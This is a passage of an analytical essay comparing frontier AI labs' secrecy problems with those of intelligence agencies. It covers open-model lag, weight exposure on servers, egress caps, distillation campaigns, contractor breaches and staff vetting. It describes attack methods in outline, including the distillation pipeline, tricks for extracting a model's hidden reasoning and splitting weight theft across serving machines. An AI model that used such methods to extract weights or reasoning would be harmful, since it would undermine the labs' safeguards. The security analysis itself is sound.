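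Los Alamos had measures similar to several in SL5, such as on-site housing and travel limits, but it did not strictly compartmentalize its scientists' work. Doing so would have kept Fuchs from learning about some of his colleagues' work, but he would still have known one of the project's most valuable secrets because he worked on implosion himself. An AI lab that assigns its best researchers to its most important method likewise has to trust them to keep it secret.

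### How soon open models catch up

Some secrets are worth stealing for much longer than others. The weights of a lab's model lose most of their value to a thief roughly when anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as good.

Several groups have measured how long that takes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes estimates for general ability and for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on how long a task each model can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between an open model's release and the first closed model on public sale with the same score. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

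| Measured by | Ability | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days for the best open model when it came out, 93 days a month later |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
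| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

On this evidence, a frontier model's general abilities stay exclusive for about three or four months after release, and its hacking abilities for about half a year. The gap grows until the next open release shrinks it, which is why Raschka's figure rose from 64 days to 93 in a month.

These figures understate how long the weights are worth stealing, because they count only from a model's release. If a lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, a thief who steals it as soon as it is finished has seven months' use of it. The lag could also lengthen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

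The lag also depends on how well labs keep secrets. Some open developers may have caught up partly by distilling closed models. If so, better secrecy would slow them down, and the labs' weights would be worth guarding for longer.

Insights vary more in how long they give an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some do so for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone finds a better method or discovers the same one independently. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers were still building leading models on it years later. If Google had been able to keep it secret, it would have outlasted many generations of weights. Outsiders can't measure how long a secret method typically lasts, because labs don't announce when they discovered one.

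### Why a source's name stays secret for decades

An agency has to protect a source's identity for as long as someone might punish the source or their family, which can be a lifetime or longer. If an agency exposes a source who retired thirty years ago, people it hopes to recruit today will notice.

American classification rules reflect this. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, automatically declassified most records of permanent historical value after 25 years. Agencies could keep some classified for 50 years. Beyond that, the order made standing exceptions only for information that would reveal a human source and for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Even those records were to be declassified after 75 years unless a review panel agreed to a further delay.

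Plenty of what an agency knows loses its value much faster. A report on where a submarine will be tomorrow is worth little next week, but the agency may still have to keep it secret to protect the source.

The risk of a leak grows greatly with time. Suppose a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year. The chance that it leaks is about 0.5 per cent over six months and about 40 per cent over fifty years. Over fifty years, the agency also has to rely on employees it hasn't hired yet and protect its files against methods of attack that haven't been invented.

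### Does a short life make the labs' task easier?

AI labs have an easier secrecy problem than intelligence agencies in one respect. A lab must constantly protect its newest model from attackers, but it doesn't accumulate decades of old models that would each be a disaster to lose. A single break-in at an agency, by contrast, can expose people who began helping it decades earlier.

When secrets go out of date quickly, a thief who wants to keep up with a lab also has to steal repeatedly. Suppose a state needs a new copy every three months, and the lab has a 20 per cent chance of catching it each time. The state has about a 41 per cent chance of going undetected for a year, and about a 7 per cent chance of going undetected for three. The need for repeated theft protects the lab much less against a spy who already works there and can get later models without breaking in.

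The benefit shrinks if the thief uses the stolen model for AI research. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreleased models are especially valuable to China because they could help its developers build the next generation. Suppose a stolen model makes a thief's researchers 50 per cent faster for six months. They do nine months' work in that time, so they remain three months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, even after the stolen model is no longer special. A stolen intelligence report rarely gives its reader a comparable lasting lead.

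The theft's share of that gain depends on what else the researchers could have used. If open models would have made them 30 per cent faster anyway, the stolen one added only about five weeks. The article doesn't estimate the speed-up, and a country short of chips couldn't run enough copies of the model to get the full benefit. But AI does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so a thief's gain is likely to grow too.

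A model can also be dangerous long after better ones exist. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. It did this even though it trailed the best closed models at hacking by six to seven months. Governments still guard early nuclear weapon designs for the same reason, since a bomb built to an obsolete 1945 design could still destroy a city.

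However, open models keep catching up with closed ones, whereas nobody has published complete bomb designs. If an open model will soon match a dangerous closed one, stealing the closed model brings the danger forward by a few months. Those months still matter, because AISI describes them as time for defenders to prepare, and a thief who takes a model before its release could use the whole period without the defenders knowing.

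This limit on the damage lasts only as long as developers keep releasing capable open models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. If governments banned them, or if open developers fell years behind, a stolen model with dangerous abilities would stay rare for much longer, and a lab would have to keep guarding its models long after it stopped selling them.

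## Can a lab keep a model secret while selling access to it?

A lab can in principle sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret, because customers receive only the model's answers. But to serve customers it doesn't know, the lab has to run copies of the weights on many machines in more places, often in buildings that other companies own, and let data flow out of them constantly. Customers can also use the answers to train their own models.

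### Where the readable copies are

A server has to load the model's weights into its accelerators' memory before it can answer requests. It keeps them there while it is in service, because reloading a terabyte for every request would take too long.

Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone fill five chips, and a lab might use eight to leave room for the conversations in progress. Each group of eight holds one complete copy of the model and serves many users at once. Suppose each group generates 5,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, typically a bit less than a word). A lab whose customers receive a trillion tokens a day generates 11.6 million a second on average, so it needs about 2,300 copies of the model. The real number depends heavily on the model and the chips.

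| Where the weights are | Their form | Who could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's main store | Encrypted | Lab staff who can use the key |
| The link to a data centre, and the disks there | Encrypted | The data centre's staff, who would also need the key |
| A server's ordinary memory during loading | Readable, unless the lab uses encryption in use | Anyone who controls the operating system or the cloud company's administrative tools |
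| The accelerators' memory during service | Readable by the chips | Anyone who controls the software running the model, and possibly someone who can tamper with the hardware |
| Memory contents saved after a crash | Readable, unless the lab encrypts them or turns this feature off | Engineers tracking down the fault |

A popular model is in service all day, so the lab always has readable copies of it. Many of them are on machines rented from a cloud company. That company's technicians replace failed parts, its engineers maintain the software that starts the servers, and its managers decide who may enter the building.

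### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it claims to stop, and defines them by their access to systems that process weights. In a long online argument over version 2.2 of its security policy, people disagreed about whether this includes a cloud company's staff. A critic had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the necessary access. An Anthropic employee thought the term also included people at partner companies. The critic replied that this reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the attackers Anthropic claims to stop.

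The employee then explained that the excluded group was people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom probably worked at Anthropic. On this reading, a data centre technician who can touch the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights is an ordinary attacker, and Anthropic does claim to be well protected against ordinary attackers. The critic doubted that it was, arguing that a moderately skilled team could read the weights from a typical rack while it was running the model if an executive helped them get around supervision. The employee didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and the critic was offering a best guess.

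Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that even its most senior administrators cannot read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that an administrator could log in and copy the file. It is weaker evidence about attacks by people who can open the machine, which commercial chipmakers' protections don't cover.

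The definition affects what Anthropic has promised, but not who can reach the machines. American intelligence agencies also rent computers from Amazon, but theirs are in separate data centres that staff with security clearances run and that have no connection to the public internet. A lab that sells to the public can't disconnect its servers from the public internet.

### How much has to leave every day

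At 4 bytes a token, a trillion tokens a day is 4 terabytes of legitimate text. A single egress limit high enough to allow all of it would also allow a thief to copy out the 1-terabyte model in 6 hours. A thief could instead add just 1 per cent to the normal traffic and finish in 25 days, and a popular service's traffic can easily vary by more than 1 per cent from one day to the next.

The lab can do much better by capping the output of each group of chips, not just each site. In the example, one group sends out about 1.7 gigabytes of text a day. If its cap is twice that, a thief who controls the group can take 1.7 gigabytes a day and needs about 19 months to copy the model. But every group has a copy of the same model, so a thief who controls a hundred groups can take a different hundredth from each and finish in six days. One who controls the software on all 2,300 can finish in six hours.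 Separate caps therefore protect well against someone who has broken into one machine, but much less against someone who has reached the tools the lab uses to manage all its machines, which is where a capable state would probably aim.

The lab can also check that outgoing data looks like ordinary language. Raw weights don't, so the thief would have to disguise them as text, which would make the file several times larger and the theft slower.

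### How distillation works

A customer can take some of a model's abilities without ever touching its weights. In distillation, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers do this to their own models all the time. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash. What US labs object to is competitors doing it to their models without permission, which usually goes like this:

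1. The competitor gets access to the teacher, often through false accounts or a reseller.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks, such as programming problems, and saves the answers. If it can, it also gets the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering.
3. It throws out the bad answers and tidies the rest, sometimes using the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.
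5. It tests the student and collects more answers wherever the student is weak.

In the fourth step, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a 10 per cent chance, the penalty is about 2.3. If training raises the chance to 50 per cent, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Over billions of tokens, the student learns to write much like the teacher.

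The original distillation technique, from 2015, trained a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers usually see only the text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a stronger model wrote.

### The 2026 campaigns

In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini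 and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was central to how they developed their own models.

The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this falls short of saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

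Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives far larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
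|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

All these figures come from the accusers, and only the labs can see the traffic. But the US government and Anthropic describe the same methods, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a similar operation against OpenAI's models that began in July.

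An egress limit does not help against distillation, because distillation uses the answers the lab intends to send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the total was 0.6 per cent of the trillion tokens in the example. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, which a programmer with several AI agents could plausibly make.

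Labs therefore have to work out who is behind each account, and the distillers make that difficult. According to Anthropic, they use proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed its answers off as their own models' work and kept copies for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so a conversation can end up in a competitor's training data even when the person who had it did nothing wrong.

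### What distillation copies

The student learns to behave like the teacher, at least on tasks similar to those in its training data. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student can also pick up some of the teacher's general reasoning, which can help it with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if few of the saved answers concern either subject.

The distiller doesn't get the weights, and it needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from and chips to train it. The student is usually worse than the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the distillers couldn't reproduce the full capabilities of American models and were making similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards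 against misuse. Distillation therefore damages a lab less than theft of its weights, but the lab still loses control over how people use the abilities it developed.

The teacher's reasoning is especially useful for training, so labs now hide most of it. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes Anthropic's test of this. A student model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent.

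Distillers have found ways to get the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's system gives a customer's software an encrypted reference to the reasoning so that the model can continue it in the next request. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into text. In OpenAI's case, the operators also got the reasoning by manipulating the model through ordinary requests, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

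The labs say their defences have improved a lot since then. In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence showed distillers were harvesting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning worked 54 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

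Those are large improvements, but a distiller needs only one method that works. Anthropic caught one lab sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning, and then using the few that succeeded in a larger campaign. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 tricks work, the distiller has 24 working methods. If Anthropic's defences cut a campaign the size of Alibaba's by 90 per cent, the distiller would still get the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as three labs together had collected by February.

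Distillers can also move to whichever lab has the weakest defences. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model that later turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Anthropic says its safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to another American lab's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade the answers. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from these efforts.

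### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Labs also give access to people who aren't customers, including contractors who rate a model's answers or try to make it misbehave. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models this way between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic vetted them.

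In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a breach. Several people working for data-labelling companies had exploited a security weakness to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release to the public. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into Anthropic's core networks.

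Bloomberg had reported a similar incident that month. According to Fortune's (2026) account of that report, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. This may well be the incident Anthropic described, but its description isn't enough to confirm that.

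Anthropic shut off the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done that with a stolen copy of the weights, which is the best argument for selling access to a model instead of handing over the file. But Anthropic learned of the access from a tip, not from its own monitoring. If the contractors had been working for a foreign service, they could have spent those two weeks collecting answers or searching for software flaws, and Anthropic could not have taken back what they learned.

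### How agencies use their secrets

Intelligence agencies also have to expose some of their secrets to use them. The United States gives intelligence reports to its own officials and shares many of them with allies. Agencies also have to run their hacking tools on their targets' computers, where the targets may find them. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but it also spread to computers elsewhere, and in 2010 security researchers found it and analyzed its code. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can sell access without giving anyone a copy to study.

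The people who use an agency's secrets can also give them away by acting on them. In the Second World War, Britain read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. Special liaison officers took the results to commanders in the field and destroyed the papers afterwards. Before attacking a supply convoy that the decrypts had revealed, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it.

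A lab has one advantage over an intelligence agency, which can expose a source through a single careless report. A single answer from a model reveals almost nothing about its weights. Distilling the model takes answers in bulk, and collecting millions of them gives the lab a chance to notice.

But the British chose who received the decrypts, and the recipients were few enough for officers to deliver the messages by hand. Agencies today give their reports to people with clearances, who can go to prison for leaking them. They don't sell access to strangers and wouldn't knowingly let a hostile service ask their analysts a million questions. A lab that sells to the public has to answer most of the queries it receives and look for spies among its customers.

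### Can anyone protect a file in constant use for two years?

Some people with security experience think labs cannot protect their models against the strongest attackers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested calling a lab's security "state-proof" if even a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. A former security professional replied that no lab would ever reach 80 per cent, short of not creating the model. The critic argued that RAND's measures did not address several standard espionage techniques, and that labs would never accept the isolation from outside networks or the control over suppliers that RAND called for. In the critic's experience, clients who asked for a high level of assurance would refuse the only measure that could provide it, adopt a much weaker one and call the two equivalent.

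Greenblatt answered that by "top-priority" he meant one of the three cyber operations that China ranked highest that year, not one of the state's three main goals. Such an operation roughly matches the OC5 attacker on RAND's scale. The objector agreed that this was a smaller attack, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a lab to protect a file from it for two years while the file was in use.

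Greenblatt's reply describes a weaker attacker but doesn't show that any lab could hold it off. He offered the figure as a standard to aim for. The standard is demanding, because an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a risk of theft of only about 5 to 11 per cent a year. If three states each mounted one such operation independently, the chance that all three failed would be between 51 and 73 per cent.

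The objector didn't give a failure rate either, only long experience of clients who wouldn't follow advice. But the words "in use" matter, because a lab could keep an idle file on a disconnected drive in a safe, while a working model needs power, repairs, software updates and a way for people to reach it. All of these give an attacker a way in, and a model the public can pay to use needs more of them than one used only by the lab's staff.

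Most models also stay ahead of open models for less than two years, which makes the objector's challenge easier to meet for any single model. But a state that wants the lab's best current model can keep trying through several generations.

### Models that never go on sale

Anthropic uses a model it calls Model 2 "heavily" for its own coding, agent work and data generation but has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5.

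A lab with no customers doesn't have to look for distillers among millions of strangers. Anthropic says it hasn't seen any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. This is what one would expect if restricting access works. But the contractors still gained access to Mythos Preview, and a lab is less likely to spot a distiller who uses a contractor's account.

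Keeping the model for internal use can also make egress limits useful again. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and each employee's AI agents generate 10 million tokens a day. That is 200 gigabytes of text a day, a twentieth of the public service's traffic. If the lab lets all of it leave the protected network, the cap has to be high enough that a thief could take a 1-terabyte model in five days. But most of the text can stay inside if the code the agents work on is there too. If only 1 per cent has to leave, the lab can set the cap at 2 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 500 days. This works only if employees are willing to work inside the protected network and not on laptops at home.

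A lab that uses a model only internally is in a position much more like an agency's. It knows everyone who uses the model, can vet them and can watch what they do. But a large lab's staff and their agents still use the model all day on thousands of chips. If the lab rents those chips, the cloud company's technicians can reach them whether or not the model is for sale.

The model's abilities can also leak through the lab's own products. A lab that uses an internal model to write training data for the models it sells is distilling the internal model into them, so a competitor who then distils the public model gets some of the internal model's abilities. An agency does something similar when it rewrites a secret report so that more people can read it, and it has the same difficulty judging how much of the original a careful reader could reconstruct.

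## Are a lab's staff a greater risk than an agency's?

An individual lab employee is probably a greater risk than an individual agency employee. Most lab employees have joined recently, many are foreign citizens, and nobody has investigated them as thoroughly as a government investigates its agency staff. But the risk to a secret also depends on how many people have access to it, and a lab can give very few people access to its model weights.

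### The two workforces in numbers

The *New York Times* put Anthropic's staff at 160 in July 2023. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a website post with no named author, put it at roughly 5,000 by June 2026. If both figures are about right, at least 97 per cent of the staff had been there for less than three years, and Anthropic would have had to hire more than 30 people a week, plus replacements for those who left. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and now has thousands. Google doesn't publish a headcount for DeepMind.

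The best public figures for the staff of US intelligence agencies come from a budget document that Edward Snowden gave to journalists. It put the total at about 107,000 in 2013, including about 21,600 at the CIA. Many more people hold security clearances, because soldiers, diplomats and contractors need them too. The US intelligence director's office counted about 5.1 million people who held a clearance or were eligible for one in 2013, and about 4 million in 2017. More than a million of them were cleared to Top Secret, though compartmentation kept each from seeing most of the secrets at that level.

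Labs also seem to lose staff faster than agencies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. These rates imply yearly losses of about 11, 12 and 18 per cent. The *Washington Post* reported in 2018 that the National Security Agency was losing 5.6 per cent of its scientific and technical staff a year, and 8 or 9 per cent of its hackers. The comparison is rough because the lab figures cover recent recruits, who tend to leave more readily than longer-serving staff.

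If a lab of 5,000 loses 11 per cent of its staff in a year, 550 people leave knowing some of its methods, and many go to competitors. Most take nothing they shouldn't. But Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI alleged in a lawsuit that one of its researchers had stolen secrets to take to OpenAI.

The CIA hires only US citizens, while frontier AI labs also hire foreigners, though none publishes what share of its staff they make up. The closest available figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced the careers of leading AI researchers. Of those working at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and some of the researchers who studied in China have since become US citizens.

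### What a clearance adds to an ordinary background check

An applicant for a Top Secret clearance fills in a form of more than a hundred pages about their homes, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel, and relatives and friends abroad. Lying on the form is a crime. After an investigation, officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money trouble and personal conduct.

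| | US agency, Top Secret | Typical private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | US citizens only, with rare exceptions at lower levels | Anyone with the right to work |
| The applicant's past | Up to ten years of homes, jobs and foreign contacts, with interviews | Criminal records, degrees, past jobs and references |
| Government intelligence files | Investigators can search them | No access |
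| Polygraph | Standard at some agencies, including the CIA | Illegal for most job applicants since 1988 |
| After hiring | Automatic checks of criminal, financial and travel records; a duty to report foreign contacts | Mostly monitoring of work accounts and devices |

The automatic checks are called continuous vetting. Investigators used to recheck Top Secret holders only about every five years, so new debts or a new foreign friend could go unnoticed for years. The Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in continuous vetting by late 2021.

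Intelligence agencies' screening has a poor record of catching spies. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its entry checks and a later polygraph, and spied for about 16 years. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraphs while selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph in that time.

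Polygraphs are poor at finding spies partly because spies are so rare. In 2003 the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 innocent people would fail too, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. Any test for something so rare has this problem, including a lab's scans of its employees' behaviour for signs of spying.

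But famous spies are by definition the ones vetting missed. Nobody can count the people whom vetting rejected or deterred, or who confessed to something under polygraph. It is also too early to judge continuous vetting by its results, and its automatic checks cover only what is recorded in a database. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted hundreds of secret documents in an online chat group. His superiors had warned him about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but let him keep his access.

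The labs do more than a typical employer. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). OpenAI has installed turnstiles and keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired former intelligence officers. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its main AI lab. None of these companies has published how many risky applicants or employees its checks have found.

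A lab may still be better than the agencies at tracking who opens sensitive files, because most of its sensitive work happens on company computers. Ames carried paper documents out of the CIA in shopping bags, and no log recorded it. The lab loses this advantage if employees can photograph screens or record meetings.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The best-documented recent case of a suspected insider at a lab is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing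 Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The case involves no stolen weights and, so far, no charge of spying.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They say security cameras showed him near the room on several dates before the discovery, and that he was not authorized to attend meetings there. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, they also say he went back to check behind the television after installing the device. He has pleaded not guilty.

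In later filings, prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that they accuse him of using his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that would encrypt its recordings.

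Prosecutors cited the alleged Saudi contacts when they argued that Alfozan would flee. They say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to come home and work on a new AI venture. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" this person wrote in May, according to the filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors say Alfozan answered "100", which they read as agreement. ABC News reports that, according to prosecutors, he also told the same person he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

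Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and infant son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond, and Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque. On 19 October Tse ordered him held without bail.

Alfozan's lawyers say the flight was for about two months of paternity leave, and that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. They add that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020, and had a citizenship interview the following month.

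On 24 November Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, but prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. The next day they asked another judge to send Alfozan back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

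The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, and no court has yet tested the evidence. Prosecutors haven't said what they think Alfozan meant to do with the recordings. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. There is strong public evidence that someone bugged the room, but little that a state was behind it.

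OpenAI found the recorder an estimated two days after it was installed, while the Soviet bug in Moscow went undetected for seven years. But if prosecutors are right about the September recordings, someone had been taping conversations inside the company for weeks before anyone noticed.

A US agency would not have hired Alfozan in 2025, because he wasn't a citizen. If he had applied after becoming one, investigators would have asked about his Saudi bank accounts, his contacts in the royal family and his role as a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. All of these could be innocent, and a clearance decision would have depended on whether they left him open to pressure. A private employer can ask about outside business interests, but it can't easily check the answers abroad.

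An agency would also have had a second chance to stop the recording, because it bans personal electronics from its secure rooms and searches those rooms for hidden devices. These rules apply even to people it has already decided to trust.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, before selling shares to the public. In it, as quoted by Constantin, the company writes that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

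In such filings, companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors learn little from the warning about pressure. The statement about false identities is better evidence because Anthropic says it has already happened. But the statement covers attempts, so readers can't tell whether anyone got a job.

North Korea has shown that such attempts can succeed. In 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Koreans posing as other people had obtained remote technical jobs at more than 100 American companies. The applicant uses a stolen identity, and an accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it on so that the worker can log in from abroad. An ordinary background check doesn't help much, because the stolen name belongs to someone with a clean record. An investigator who showed the applicant's photograph to that person's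 neighbours and former colleagues would probably discover the fraud quickly. A lab can get some of the same protection cheaply by making every new employee collect their laptop in person.

### Three thousand people with access, or fifty

An online critic of Anthropic estimated that as few as 50 people have the access needed to steal the company's weights, or as many as 3,000 if partner companies' staff count. That difference affects the risk much more than any plausible improvement in vetting would.

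If each of the *n* people with access has a probability *p* = 1/10,000 of betraying the lab in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People with access | Each person's yearly chance | At least one betrayal in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 78% |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

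A lab that vets its staff badly but gives only 50 people access to the weights can be safer than an agency that vets very well but shows a report to 3,000. Even if each of the 50 were five times as risky as each of the 3,000, the lab's total risk would be far lower. The totals would be equal only if each of the 50 were 60 times as risky.

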